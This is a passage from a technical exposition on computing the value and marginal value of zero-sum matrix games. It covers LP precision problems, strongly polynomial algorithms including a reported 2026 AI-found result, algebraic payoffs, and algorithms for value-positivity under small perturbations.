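In the second case, row 2 falls short of v by only δ. Common LP solvers accept violations of about 10⁻⁶ by default, and δ is a trillion times smaller, so the solver treats row 2 as optimal and reports the rate at which row 2 improves.

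If the number used for v is too high, no strategy guarantees it, so no x satisfies the constraints. If it is too low, the LP is feasible but unbounded. We saw that adding λx to σ and λv to w, for an optimal x and the true v, leaves the objective unchanged because the increase in w exactly offsets the larger σ. When the objective uses a number smaller than v, the increase in w outweighs the larger σ, so the objective grows without limit as λ increases. Any rounding error in v therefore makes the second LP either infeasible or unbounded.

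We can repair the LP by choosing a slack η > 0 and replacing v with v − η in the optimality constraints and with v + η in the objective. This version always has a finite optimum, which is the value of N when both players may use strategies that are optimal to within η. In the example, the row player may put a weight of up to η/δ on row 2, so the LP returns η/δ if η < δ and 1 otherwise. For the answer to be close to 0, η must be much smaller than δ, so we still need numbers with as many digits as the payoffs have.

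The marginal value is a discontinuous function of M, so no algorithm can compute it reliably from a rounded M. In the example, it is 0 for every positive δ but jumps to 1 at δ = 0, where the two rows tie in M. The value of the game is continuous, because it never changes by more than the largest change in any payoff.

Whether the "wrong" answer matters depends on the purpose. If ε is 0.01, the value of the changed game is 0.01 − δ. The estimate 1 · ε is off by only δ, while using the true marginal value would give no change at all. The true marginal value describes only changes smaller than 2⁻⁶⁰, so someone whose payoffs are measurements, with errors far larger than δ, would usually prefer the answer with slack.

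Estimating the marginal value from near-optimal strategies can go as badly wrong as using a rounded v. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ϵ) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, give a 3 × 3 example with γ, 2γ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, for a tiny γ. Each player's only optimal strategy is (2, 1, 2γ)/(3 + 2γ). If the row player plays row 3 and the column player plays column 1, each is within γ of optimal, since she guarantees 0 and he never pays more than γ. Yet both strategies are far from the optimal ones. If the payoff in row 3 and column 1 increases, this near-optimal pair gives an estimate of 1 for the rate at which the value of the game rises, because the players always choose that cell. The true rate is the product of the optimal probabilities of row 3 and column 1, about 4γ/9. With γ = 10⁻⁹, the estimate is too large by a factor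 of more than two billion.

### Getting v exactly

Because the denominator of v is bounded, we can also recover v exactly from a close enough approximation. Two different fractions with denominators at most Q differ by at least 1/Q². So if an approximation to v is off by less than 1/(2Q²), v is the only such fraction that close to it, and we can find v quickly from the approximation's continued fraction expansion. For the 10 × 10 game with payoffs up to 100, the solver has to get about 171 binary places right. An interior-point method has to make about three times as much progress to reach that accuracy as to reach 53 places.

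Other methods are too slow to reach this accuracy. Many algorithms for enormous games, such as poker, use simple steps in which each player gradually improves against the other. Anagnostides and Sandholm point out that the number of steps these algorithms need usually grows like a power of 1/error. Here that would be a power of 10⁵¹. In some gradient methods, the number of steps is proportional to the number of correct digits, but the constant of proportionality can be exponentially large in the length of the game's description.

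A shorter method in practice is to run an ordinary floating-point solver on the value LP and note which rows and columns it uses and which constraints hold with equality. These define a small system of linear equations, which can be solved in exact fractions to get x, y and v. If an exact check confirms that Mᵀx ≥ v ≥ My, then v is correct even if the solver was unreliable. If the check fails, the procedure can be repeated with more digits. The same procedure works for the marginal-value LP and its dual, where two feasible solutions with equal objectives prove that both are optimal.

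### Games too large to write down

Polynomial time means that the running time is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the written-out input, so the bound isn't useful for a game whose payoffs have exponentially many digits. For example, a payoff of 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ can be specified in one line, but it has about 10³⁰ binary digits, too many for an algorithm to read in practice.

The number of rows and columns can also grow exponentially with the length of the game's description. In a Boolean game, each player controls some variables that can be true or false, and a logical formula determines who wins. In matching pennies, for example, each player controls one variable, and the first player wins if the two differ. If each player controls 50 variables, the formula may still fit on one line, but each player has 2⁵⁰ pure strategies, and the payoff table has about 10³⁰ cells.

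Writing out the table and solving its LP always works, but it takes exponential time in the length of the formula. Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, proved that deciding whether the value of a two-player zero-sum Boolean game exceeds a given threshold is EXP-complete, so every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into this one in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. Unlike most hardness results, this one doesn't rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

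Computing the marginal value of such games is at least as hard as computing their value. If every payoff in M is 0, which can be described in one line, the marginal value in direction N is the value of N, so a fast algorithm for marginal values would also be a fast algorithm for values.

A short description doesn't always make a game hard, though. The ranking game between two search engines reduces to one modest LP over a short list of probabilities. Farina and Pipis cover another kind of game, in which one player has exponentially many strategies and a compact list of probabilities may not exist. Their algorithm computes exact solutions in polynomial time if it can call a procedure that, given any strategy of one player, finds a good enough reply for the other. The reply doesn't have to be the best one, which is NP-hard to find in some of these games even though a good enough one is easy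 to find.

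## Must the running time depend on the length of the payoffs?

A game with ten rows and ten columns takes longer to solve if its payoffs have 3,000 digits than if they have 3, because just reading the table means reading 300,000 digits instead of 300. Khachiyan's and Karmarkar's methods also need more additions, multiplications and comparisons when the payoffs are longer, but it is less obvious whether every method must. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of these operations is at most a fixed power of the number of rows and columns, whatever the length of the entries, and if the numbers it produces along the way stay short. Nobody knew whether linear programming had such an algorithm until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI published one that an AI model had found.

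### Why longer payoffs mean more steps

Suppose a game has one column and two rows, and the two 3,000-digit payoffs differ only in the last digit. The row player wants the larger payoff, which a single comparison finds. An interior-point method instead gets a fixed number of digits closer to the optimum with each batch of iterations, so it needs to gain about 3,000 digits before it can distinguish the two rows.

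The same thing happens in the 10 × 10 games. The determinant bound limits the length of the denominator of v, and that limit determines how accurate an approximation must be for only one possible fraction to fit it.

| 10 × 10 game | 3-digit payoffs | 3,000-digit payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the table | 300 | 300,000 |
| Longest possible denominator of v, in digits | 36 | 30,006 |
| Decimal places needed to identify v | 72 | 60,012 |
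| Operations to solve 11 linear equations by elimination | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

An interior-point method starts with an error about as large as the payoffs. In the worst case it has to gain about 75 digits in the first game and about 63,000 in the second, so the second takes some 840 times as many iterations. The last line of the table is for the case where we already know which rows and columns the optimal strategies use. The ten weights and the value then solve at most 11 linear equations, and elimination takes the same number of operations however long the coefficients are.

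We can make the number of operations independent of the number of digits in the payoffs by trying every square submatrix, but there are exponentially many. The ellipsoid method avoids this exponential growth, though its operation count grows with the number of digits. The hard part was finding a method that avoids both problems.

A strongly polynomial algorithm also cannot round numbers. Rounding to ten significant digits requires finding out how large the number is, and *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* points out that under these rules one cannot even approximate the logarithm of a large number to within a constant. Without rounding, the numbers in an interior-point method may become exponentially long. The algorithm also cannot use continued fractions to recover v from an approximation, because the expansion gets longer as the fraction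 does.

### Smale's ninth problem

Nimrod Megiddo defined the notion in 1983, under the name "genuinely polynomial". In 1998 Stephen Smale listed finding such an algorithm for linear programming as the ninth of his problems for the twenty-first century. He posed it in the real-number model, an idealised computer on which the entries may be any real numbers. An algorithm that is strongly polynomial on ordinary computers also takes polynomially many steps in this model, but the converse can fail.

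Éva Tardos made the first big advance in 1985, with a strongly polynomial algorithm for sending goods around a network at the lowest cost. A year later she extended the idea to LPs that maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where A has integer entries. Her method rounds c and solves the easier problem. From that solution it identifies a variable that must equal one of its bounds in an optimal solution of the original problem, fixes it there, and repeats with the smaller LP. The number of operations depends on the number of variables and on the logarithm of the largest determinant of a square submatrix of A, but not on the lengths of b and c.

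This is of limited help with games, because the payoffs in the value LP are all in A, and b and c contain only zeros and ones. If the payoffs are small integers, Tardos's bound is strongly polynomial, but Khachiyan's bound then also depends only on the number of rows and columns, because the table's entries are all short. In the marginal-value LP, v appears only in b and c, so Tardos's bound does not depend on its length. The bound still depends on the length of the payoffs of M and N, which are in A.

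Interior-point methods can also need exponentially many steps when the numbers in the input are very long. These methods follow a curve to the optimum, called the central path, by taking straight steps that stay near it, so they need at least as many steps as there are segments in the shortest chain of line segments near the curve. In 2018 Allamigeon, Benchimol, Gaubert and Joswig constructed LPs, each with one adjustable number, for which every such chain has exponentially many segments once that number is large enough. They proved this for the usual logarithmic penalty, and later work covers every penalty of the standard kind. The result is consistent with the bound of about √n·L iterations for n variables and input length L, because the adjustable number must have exponentially many digits.

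Allamigeon and four colleagues then designed an interior-point method that nearly matches this limit. It takes at most about n¹·⁵ times as many iterations as the smallest possible number of segments. So a strongly polynomial number of operations is enough to solve any class of LPs whose central paths need few segments.

Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Linear Programs*, showed that LPs with at most two non-zero entries in each row or in each column of the constraint matrix can be solved in strongly polynomial time. Besides counting segments, they had to find a starting point and keep the numbers short. An interior-point method must start strictly inside the feasible region and near the central path, and some LPs have no such point. The usual fix adds an artificial variable with a penalty large enough to make it zero at the optimum, but choosing the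 penalty requires an estimate based on the length of the input. Dadush and colleagues instead solve the problem in stages, each starting from the result of the previous one. To keep the numbers short, they write each point as a simple weighted average of corners (plus unbounded directions, if the region has any). Corners have short coordinates, so the average does too.

Some games fit this pattern. If the value is positive, we can divide the row player's strategy by her guarantee z and write u = x/z. The entries of u add up to 1/z, so her LP becomes

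minimise u₁ + … + uₘ subject to (Mᵀu)ⱼ ≥ 1 for every column j, u ≥ 0.

The constraint matrix is now the payoff table. Suppose a smuggler chooses a road between two towns and an inspector waits in one town, winning a prize only if the road starts or ends there. Each column then has two non-zero payoffs, so the 2024 theorem applies however many digits the prizes have. It doesn't apply to the marginal-value LP of the same game, where one column constraint can contain two payoffs from N, two from M and the variable w.

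### Corners that are far apart

In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that in a polytope with f sides in d dimensions, one can get from any corner to any other along at most f − d edges. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010 with a polytope that needs 5% more. His example did not rule out the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a weaker claim that the number of edges is at most some fixed power of f. If that conjecture is false, the simplex method, which walks along these edges, cannot run in polynomial time in its traditional form, whatever rule chooses the next edge.

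Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved such a bound for circuit walks, which are less restricted than walks along edges. A circuit direction is any direction an edge could have if we shifted the sides of the polytope without turning them. A circuit walk may follow any of these directions, even through the interior, but each step must go as far as the polytope allows. For a polytope given by m equations in non-negative variables, a circuit walk can get from any corner to any other in at most about m² log m steps, whatever the numbers in the equations.

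The proof uses a list of the coordinates that are positive at the target corner and already at most m times their value there. Coordinates never leave this list. A weighted sum of the coordinates that should end at zero is multiplied by at most 1 − 1/m at each step. After about m log m steps, the walk either brings one of these coordinates to exactly zero or adds a coordinate to the list. After some preliminary steps, this can happen at most 2m times, and multiplying 2m by m log m gives the bound.

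An LP solver cannot use these walks directly, because constructing them requires the optimal corner, which the solver is still looking for. Black, Nöbel and Steiner also proved that it is NP-hard to find a walk of nearly minimal length if the objective may never get worse. Natura concluded that the geometry is no obstacle to a strongly polynomial algorithm, and that the remaining difficulty was finding the walks.

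### The algorithm of November 2026

As late as 20 October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* described the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming as an outstanding open question. Five weeks later OpenAI posted nine manuscripts in its public repository. One of them, 58 pages long, contains such an algorithm, which solves Smale's ninth problem. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the algorithm is deterministic. OpenAI formalised the key claims in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step from the axioms.

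The theorem covers every LP with rational entries, with no condition on the constraint matrix. The algorithm finds an exact optimum, or shows that none exists, using a number of arithmetic operations and comparisons that is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. Research papers from before that date, including several on special classes of LPs, describe the problem as open.

A second manuscript in the same batch disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It constructs polytopes with f sides in which the distance between some corners, counted in steps along edges, grows faster than any fixed power of f. This holds even if a single step may cross a whole face, provided the face's dimension grows more slowly than every power of f. Huiberts, who works on the theory of the simplex method, accepted the disproof because of its Lean certificate, without reading the proof. Kalai,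 who led an open online collaboration on the conjecture from 2010, reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results on linear programming.

The disproof and the new algorithm do not conflict. The disproof rules out methods that only walk along edges between exact corners, and the earlier lower bounds rule out methods that only follow the central path of the given LP. A strongly polynomial algorithm must therefore do something else at least some of the time. Tardos's method, for example, changes the LP and fixes variables.

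The disproof also affects marginal values. By the construction of Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust, a polytope with far-apart corners can be the set O₁(M) of some game. If the column player has only one optimal strategy in that game, finding the marginal value means finding the corner of O₁(M) that is best against this strategy under N. A method that starts at another optimal corner and moves along the edges of O₁(M) may need more steps than any fixed power of the size of the game.

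Neither result helps much in solving an ordinary game. When payoffs have 16 digits or fewer, interior-point solvers usually finish the LP in dozens of iterations, so a strongly polynomial method would save little time. Such a method has an advantage when the payoffs have very many digits relative to the size of the table.

Huiberts makes a similar point about the disproof. The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹. Practical simplex codes also don't follow exact edges. Among other things, they shift the constraints slightly, and she and her co-authors had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with suitable shifts. In her view, the disproof shows that the shifts provably help, since no polynomial bound is possible without them.

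### What changes for the marginal value

The strongly polynomial algorithm solves both the value LP and the marginal-value LP, so computing the marginal value of an m × n game takes a number of operations at most a fixed power of m + n. The bound is therefore the same for the two 10 × 10 games from the start of this section.

The algorithm still has to pass the exact value of v from the first LP to the second. In the game with 3,000-digit payoffs, the numerator and denominator of v can have about 60,000 digits in total. A longer v no longer increases the number of operations, but it makes some of them slower. Multiplying two 3-digit numbers by the school method takes 9 products of digits, and multiplying two 3,000-digit numbers takes 9 million. Faster multiplication methods reduce this difference but don't eliminate it.

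The running time on a real computer must depend on the length of the payoffs, if only because the computer has to read them, but the number of operations does not have to.

### Payoffs that are not rational

All of this assumes that the payoffs are fractions. The number √2 has no finite decimal expansion, but it can be described finitely as the positive solution of t² = 2. Solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients are called algebraic numbers. They can appear in a payoff table, for example when an entry is the value of a stochastic game.

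In the game with rows (√2, 0) and (0, 1), each player's unique optimal strategy is (√2 − 1, 2 − √2), and the value is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Raising the payoff in row 1 and column 1 raises the value at the rate (√2 − 1)² = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172.

Every number here has the form a + b√2, where a and b are rational. A program can store it as the pair (a, b) and calculate exactly:

(a + b√2)(c + d√2) = (ac + 2bd) + (ad + bc)√2.

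Comparisons are exact too. To find the sign of 99 − 70√2, the program compares 99² = 9,801 with 2 · 70² = 9,800. The first is larger, so the number is positive, though it is only about 0.005.

Exactness matters because the marginal value can jump when two rows tie. Suppose a game has one column and its two payoffs are (1 + √2)² and 3 + 2√2. These are equal, and if a + b√2 is stored as the pair (a, b), both are stored as (3, 2). If the second payoff rises at rate 1 while the first stays fixed, the marginal value is 1. A program that uses rounded decimals may find the first payoff larger by one unit in the last digit and report 0.

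For a polynomial-time algorithm we also need something to replace the bit-size. The ellipsoid method can stop only if we have a bound on how close to zero a non-zero quantity can be. For a fraction, the length of the denominator gives this bound. Ilan Adler and Peter Beling solved the problem for algebraic numbers in the 1990s using conjugates, the other solutions of the same polynomial equation. The conjugate of 99 − 70√2 is 99 + 70√2, and their product is 9,801 − 9,800 = 1. If a and b are integers and a + b√2 isn't zero, its product with its conjugate is a non-zero integer. The number therefore cannot be closer to zero than 1 divided by the absolute value of its conjugate.

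The same argument works for any algebraic number whose minimal polynomial has integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1. Multiplying all the payoffs by a suitable integer puts them in this form. If the polynomial has degree d and no root is larger than T in absolute value, with T ≥ 1, then a non-zero root has absolute value at least 1/Tᵈ⁻¹. Adler and Beling replace the bit-size of a number with the logarithm of the absolute value of its largest conjugate. Their version of the ellipsoid method runs in time polynomial in the dimensions of the LP, this size, and the degree of the number system that contains all the entries. In 2001 Beling showed that the exact arithmetic and comparisons also take polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

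A high degree can greatly increase the work of computing the answer. The degree is 2 with √2 alone and 4 with √2 and √3, and the square root of each further prime doubles it. If a table contains the square roots of the first ten primes, the degree is 1,024, and a program that generalises the pairs above stores each number as a list of 1,024 fractions. A 10 × 10 table with a different prime under each root has degree 2¹⁰⁰.

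On Smale's idealised computer, a strongly polynomial algorithm takes the same number of steps whether the payoffs are integers or square roots. If the payoffs have the form a + b√2, with a and b rational, an ordinary computer can imitate each step with a few operations on fractions. But the definition of a strongly polynomial algorithm requires intermediate numbers to stay short only when the inputs are rational, so someone would have to prove separately that they stay short for these payoffs.

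Some payoffs are not algebraic, meaning that they solve no polynomial equation with integer coefficients. In the sensor-scheduling game, each payoff contains the logarithm of a probability, and the natural logarithm of any positive fraction other than 1 is not algebraic. A program can compute such a payoff to any number of digits, so it can eventually detect a difference between two rows. But no finite number of digits is enough to prove that two rows tie, and the marginal value may depend on that tie.

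## What does the marginal value leave unsaid about small changes?

One way to avoid the marginal-value LP is to pick one tiny ε, solve the ordinary LPs for M and M + εN, and divide the difference between the two values by ε. This works if ε is small enough, but finding out how small it has to be takes some effort. The marginal value is also limited because it is a single number. When it is 0, the value of the game may still rise, fall or stay the same as ε increases from 0.

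### Dividing by a tiny ε

The Shapley–Snow formula gives the value of M + εN at any ε as the determinant of some square submatrix divided by the sum of its cofactors, both of which are polynomials in ε. Different values of ε may need different submatrices, but there are only finitely many, and two different ratios of polynomials agree at only finitely many points. Since the value is continuous, it can switch from one ratio to another only where the two agree. So it follows one formula from 0 to a first breakpoint, another from there to the next, and so on. In the running example, the first formula is (1 + 6ε)/(1 + 3ε) and the first breakpoint is 1/3.

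Beyond the first breakpoint, the quotient may be unrelated to the marginal value. Hansen and colleagues describe an n × n game with 1s on the diagonal and 0s below it. Each row alternates between −1 and 0 to the right of the diagonal. For n = 3 the rows are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1), and the value is 1/6. In general the value u is 1/(F − 2), where F is the Fibonacci number with index n + 3.

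Now add a column of zeros, and let the change lower every payoff in the other columns by ε. The column player can pay nothing by playing the new column, or he can play the old game, which now costs him u − ε. The value is therefore 0 until ε reaches u, and u − ε after that. The marginal value is 0 for every n, but the quotient at ε = 10⁻⁶ is not:

| n | u | Quotient at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/231 | 0 |
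| 30 | 1/3,524,576 | −0.716 |
| 50 | 1/53,316,291,171 | −0.99998 |

Making ε smaller magnifies rounding error. A computer that works with 16 digits gets each value wrong by about 10⁻¹⁶, and the quotient divides that error by ε. In the running example, the exact quotient is 3/(1 + 3ε), which is about 9ε too low, and rounding adds an error of about 10⁻¹⁶/ε. The computed quotient has about seven correct digits when ε = 10⁻⁸ and none when ε = 10⁻¹⁶.

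Chatterjee and colleagues prove that one size of ε is safe for every game of a given size. They let the payoffs be polynomials in ε of degree K, so a change from M to M + εN has K = 1. (This K is not the bound on the entries of N that appeared in the error estimate earlier.) If the table is m × m and its coefficients are integers between −B and B, a single formula holds from 0 up to

ε₀ = (2m⁵K²B)^(−11m²K).

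For a 10 × 10 game with payoffs up to 100 and K = 1, the base is 20 million and the exponent is −1,100, so ε₀ is about 10⁻⁸⁰³¹ and takes about 26,700 bits to write. That length is polynomial in the size of the game, but ε₀ is far smaller than the smallest positive double-precision number, about 10⁻³²⁴. Every changed cell needs a number about as long as ε₀, so the table can take up to 2.7 million bits. The marginal-value LP for the same game takes about 6,000 bits, even though v appears in it twenty times.

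Software for exact linear programming, which adds digits until an exact check succeeds, doesn't reach that far either. The solver in *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization* (Eifler, Nicolas-Thouvenin and Gleixner, 2023) stops at 1,000 bits, and an older one, QSopt_ex, stops at 3,164. None of the paper's test problems reached the limit. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) proves that with enough digits the simplex method takes the same steps in floating-point arithmetic as in exact arithmetic, but how many digits are enough depends on the problem, and a game with a payoff of 1 + 10⁻⁸⁰³¹ needs a lot of them.

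ε₀ is much smaller than it has to be. Two candidate formulas are equal only where a certain polynomial with integer coefficients is zero. The coefficient of its lowest-degree non-zero term is at least 1 in absolute value. If no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, that term outweighs all the others combined for every positive ε below 1/(1 + H), so the two formulas can't cross there. Hadamard's inequality gives H < 2¹⁸⁹ − 1 for the 10 × 10 game, so ε = 2⁻¹⁸⁹, or about 10⁻⁵⁷, is safe. Chatterjee and colleagues get a far smaller number because they bound the distance between any two roots of a polynomial, but a bound on how close a non-zero root can be to 0 is enough here.

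With this argument, the number of bits grows roughly like m·log₂ m when the payoffs are small, instead of m²·log₂ m. This bound can't be improved much more, because Hansen and colleagues also construct n × n games with payoffs 1 and −1 whose positive value is so small that, with a column of zeros added as before, ε needs about half that many bits when n is large.

Even when ε is below the first breakpoint, the quotient differs from the marginal value by a multiple of ε. For the 10 × 10 game, the denominator of the marginal value can have 348 bits, so the quotient must be accurate to about 700 binary places to identify the fraction uniquely. The marginal-value LP gives the fraction directly.

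### Two games with a rate of 0

In matching pennies, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The value is 0, and each player's only optimal strategy is (½, ½). The marginal value in direction N is therefore the average of the four entries of N. Chatterjee and colleagues give two directions in which this average is 0:

| Rows of N | Value of M + εN | Value at ε = 0.1 | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3), (0, 2) | ε²/(2 + 3ε) | 0.0043 | 0 |
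| (1, 1), (0, −2) | −ε²/(2 − ε) | −0.0053 | 0 |

In the first direction, the determinant of the changed matrix is (1 + ε)(1 + 2ε) − (1 + 3ε). The constant and linear terms cancel, leaving 2ε². Dividing this by the sum of the cofactors, 4 + 6ε, gives the value in the table. In the second direction, the determinant is −2ε².

So the marginal value is the same for a change that helps the row player and one that hurts her. Ties do not cause this, since both players have unique optimal strategies in M.

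A second derivative would settle these two cases, but not every case. Consider the 3 × 3 game

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 + ε | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 + 2ε | −1 − 4ε |
| Row 3 | −1 − 5ε | 0 | 1 + 6ε |

The determinant of the payoff matrix is (1 + ε)(1 + 2ε)(1 + 6ε) − (1 + 4ε)(1 + 5ε). The two products agree up to the ε² term, so the determinant is 12ε³. All nine cofactors are positive and equal 1 at ε = 0, so the value, which is the determinant divided by the sum of the cofactors, is about 12ε³/9 = 4ε³/3. Its first two derivatives at ε = 0 are 0, but it still rises as ε increases. Chatterjee and colleagues note that in an m × m game the lowest-order change in the value can be as high as order m, even when every payoff changes linearly.

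### Can the row player keep the old value?

Suppose we subtract val(M) from every payoff, so that M has value 0. Chatterjee and colleagues call the changing game value-positive if its value is at least 0 for every ε from 0 up to some positive number. The row player can then still guarantee at least 0, but she may need a different strategy for each ε. The game is uniformly value-positive if one fixed strategy guarantees at least 0 for all these ε.

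A game is value-positive if its marginal value is positive and is not value-positive if its marginal value is negative. If the marginal value is 0, the game may or may not be value-positive, as the two versions of matching pennies show.

Not even a positive marginal value gives the row player a fixed strategy that is safe. Take M with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1), and N with rows (2, −1) and (0, 0). The changed game is

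| M + εN | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2ε | −ε |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

The game's value is ε/(2 + 3ε), so the marginal value is ½. The row player's only optimal strategy plays row 2 with probability 3ε/(2 + 3ε). If she never plays row 2, she loses ε against column 2. If she always plays it with probability 1%, her expected payoff is 1.98ε − 0.01 against column 1 and 0.01 − 0.99ε against column 2. Neither is negative when ε lies between about 0.0051 and 0.0101, but for a smaller ε she loses against column 1. Any other fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1 also avoids a loss only on a range of ε whose lower end is above 0 and whose upper end is twice the lower.

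This matters to a player who knows that the change is small but not how small. In the running example, she can play row 1, which always gives her at least the old value of 1. In the game above, she has no strategy that guarantees the old value without knowing the size of the change, although the value rises in both games.

In Zhou's 4 × 4 game, a fixed strategy can fail even though the value doesn't change. For t > 0 the optimal strategy changes with t, and if the row player uses its limit, (⅔, ⅓, 0, 0), she loses t/3 against column 1.

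| Game | Value after subtracting val(M) | Marginal value | Value-positive? | Uniformly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, direction N | 3ε/(1 + 3ε) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Running example, direction −N | −ε/(1 + ε) | −1 | No | No |
| Rows (2ε, −ε), (−1, 1) | ε/(2 + 3ε) | ½ | Yes | No |
| Matching pennies, first direction | ε²/(2 + 3ε) | 0 | Yes | No |
| Matching pennies, second direction | −ε²/(2 − ε) | 0 | No | No |
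| Zhou's game | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

### Testing the sign at one point

Chatterjee and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for deciding whether a game is value-positive, finding the formula for its value near 0, and deciding whether it is uniformly value-positive.

The first algorithm computes the safe size ε₀, solves only the game at ε₀, and answers yes if the value there is at least 0. This is correct because, for positive ε up to ε₀, the value is a single ratio of polynomials whose numerator is either always zero or never zero, so the value has the same sign throughout. The algorithm runs in polynomial time because the bit-size of ε₀ is polynomial.

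The arithmetic must be exact. For matching pennies in the second direction, m = 2, K = 1 and B = 2, so ε₀ = 128⁻⁴⁴ = 2⁻³⁰⁸. The value there is about −2⁻⁶¹⁷, so the correct answer is no. A double-precision program can store 2⁻³⁰⁸, but it rounds 1 + 2⁻³⁰⁸ to 1, so it solves the unchanged game, finds the value 0 and returns yes. With exact fractions, the four payoffs take only about 310 bits each and the calculation is easy.

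Computing the marginal value first makes sense because a non-zero result already determines the sign. The test at ε₀ is needed only when the marginal value is 0.

The exact point where the sign first changes need not be rational. For example, the game with rows (ε, −1) and (−2, ε) has value (ε² − 2)/(2ε + 3), which changes sign at √2. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) prove in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* that for every real algebraic number α of degree m, there are m × m tables A and Q with rational entries, those of Q all positive, such that A − αQ has value 0. The value of A − zQ falls steadily as z increases and crosses zero exactly at α. They construct the tables so that, in the game A − αQ, each player has a strategy that uses every action and makes the payoff 0 whatever the opponent does.

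### Recovering the whole formula

The second algorithm finds the value as a function of ε, which contains the marginal value and all higher derivatives. Near 0 the value has the form

(a₀ + a₁ε + … + a_d ε^d) / (1 + b₁ε + … + b_d ε^d), with d = mK.

Chatterjee and colleagues find the 2mK + 1 unknown coefficients by solving the game at that many points, ε₀, ε₀/2, ε₀/3 and so on. Each point gives an equation that becomes linear in the coefficients when multiplied by the denominator, so Gaussian elimination can solve for them. A 10 × 10 game with K = 1 needs 21 points.

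We can try this by hand on the game with rows (2ε, −ε) and (−1, 1). To keep it short, suppose we know that the formula has degree 1 at the top and bottom, so that three points are enough. For this game one formula holds for all ε ≥ 0, so we don't need tiny numbers:

| ε | Value | Equation after clearing fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 5a₀ + 5a₁ − b₁ = 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/7 | 14a₀ + 7a₁ − b₁ = 2 |
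| 1/3 | 1/9 | 27a₀ + 9a₁ − b₁ = 3 |

Subtracting each equation from the next gives 9a₀ + 2a₁ = 1 and 13a₀ + 2a₁ = 1. So a₀ = 0, a₁ = ½ and b₁ = 3/2. The value is (ε/2)/(1 + 3ε/2) = ε/(2 + 3ε), and the marginal value is a₁ − a₀b₁ = ½.

If we had used the general form of degree 2 and five points, the equations would have had many solutions, since multiplying the numerator and denominator by the same factor 1 + cε changes the coefficients but not the ratio. Any solution will do, because two ratios of degree d that agree at 2d + 1 points are the same function. The numerator of their difference has degree at most 2d, so it can be zero at 2d + 1 points only if it is zero everywhere.

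The algorithm also gives the row player an optimal strategy as a function of ε. If she has several optimal strategies at each point, an LP solver may return one kind at ε₀ and another at ε₀/2, so no single formula would fit them. The algorithm therefore finds one Shapley–Snow submatrix at ε₀ and uses it at all the other points. The game on this submatrix has a unique optimal strategy at each point, and the algorithm fits each probability in that strategy as a ratio of polynomials. In the running example, rows 1 and 3 with both columns form such a submatrix, and the optimal strategy is (1, 0, 3ε)/(1 + 3ε).

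Chatterjee and colleagues decide against computing the submatrix's determinant as a polynomial because, they say, this takes exponential time in general. Expanding it term by term does take exponential time, but a determinant in only one variable can be computed quickly. It has degree at most mK, so its values at ε = 0, 1, 2, …, mK determine it, and each value is an ordinary determinant of a matrix with short entries. The cofactors can be computed the same way. Only the search for the submatrix needs a tiny ε.

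### Searching for one fixed strategy

The third algorithm decides whether a game is uniformly value-positive. If the row player fixes a strategy, her payoff in each column is a polynomial in ε, which for small ε has the same sign as its first non-zero coefficient. Her strategy is safe exactly when, in every column, that coefficient is positive or all the coefficients are 0. If the payoffs change linearly, each column has two coefficients, her payoff in M and her payoff in N.

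The algorithm gives each column a level, which is the power of ε it is currently checking. All levels start at 0. It then goes through the columns one at a time and solves an LP. The LP maximises the coefficient at that column's level, among the strategies for which no column has a negative coefficient at its own level or below. Three things can happen:

- If no strategy meets the constraints, the answer is no.
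- If the maximum is 0, every safe strategy must have a coefficient of exactly 0 there, so the column's level goes up by one and the algorithm starts again with the first column.
- If the maximum is positive, the algorithm moves on to the next column.

If the procedure gets through all the columns, the answer is yes, and the average of the strategies that solved the LPs is safe. For each column, at least one of these strategies has a positive coefficient at the column's level, and none has a negative coefficient at or below that level. A column whose level has passed K needs no LP, because its payoff is 0 for every ε.

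For matching pennies in the first direction, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and N has rows (1, −3) and (0, 2). The search takes four steps:

| Levels of columns 1 and 2 | Column checked | Largest coefficient | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | Column 1 goes to level 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | On to column 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | Column 2 goes to level 1 |
| 1, 1 | None | No strategy allowed | The answer is no |

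The constraints from M force the strategy to be (½, ½) from the start. In N, that strategy gets ½ in column 1 but −½ in column 2, and the loss shows up in the last step.

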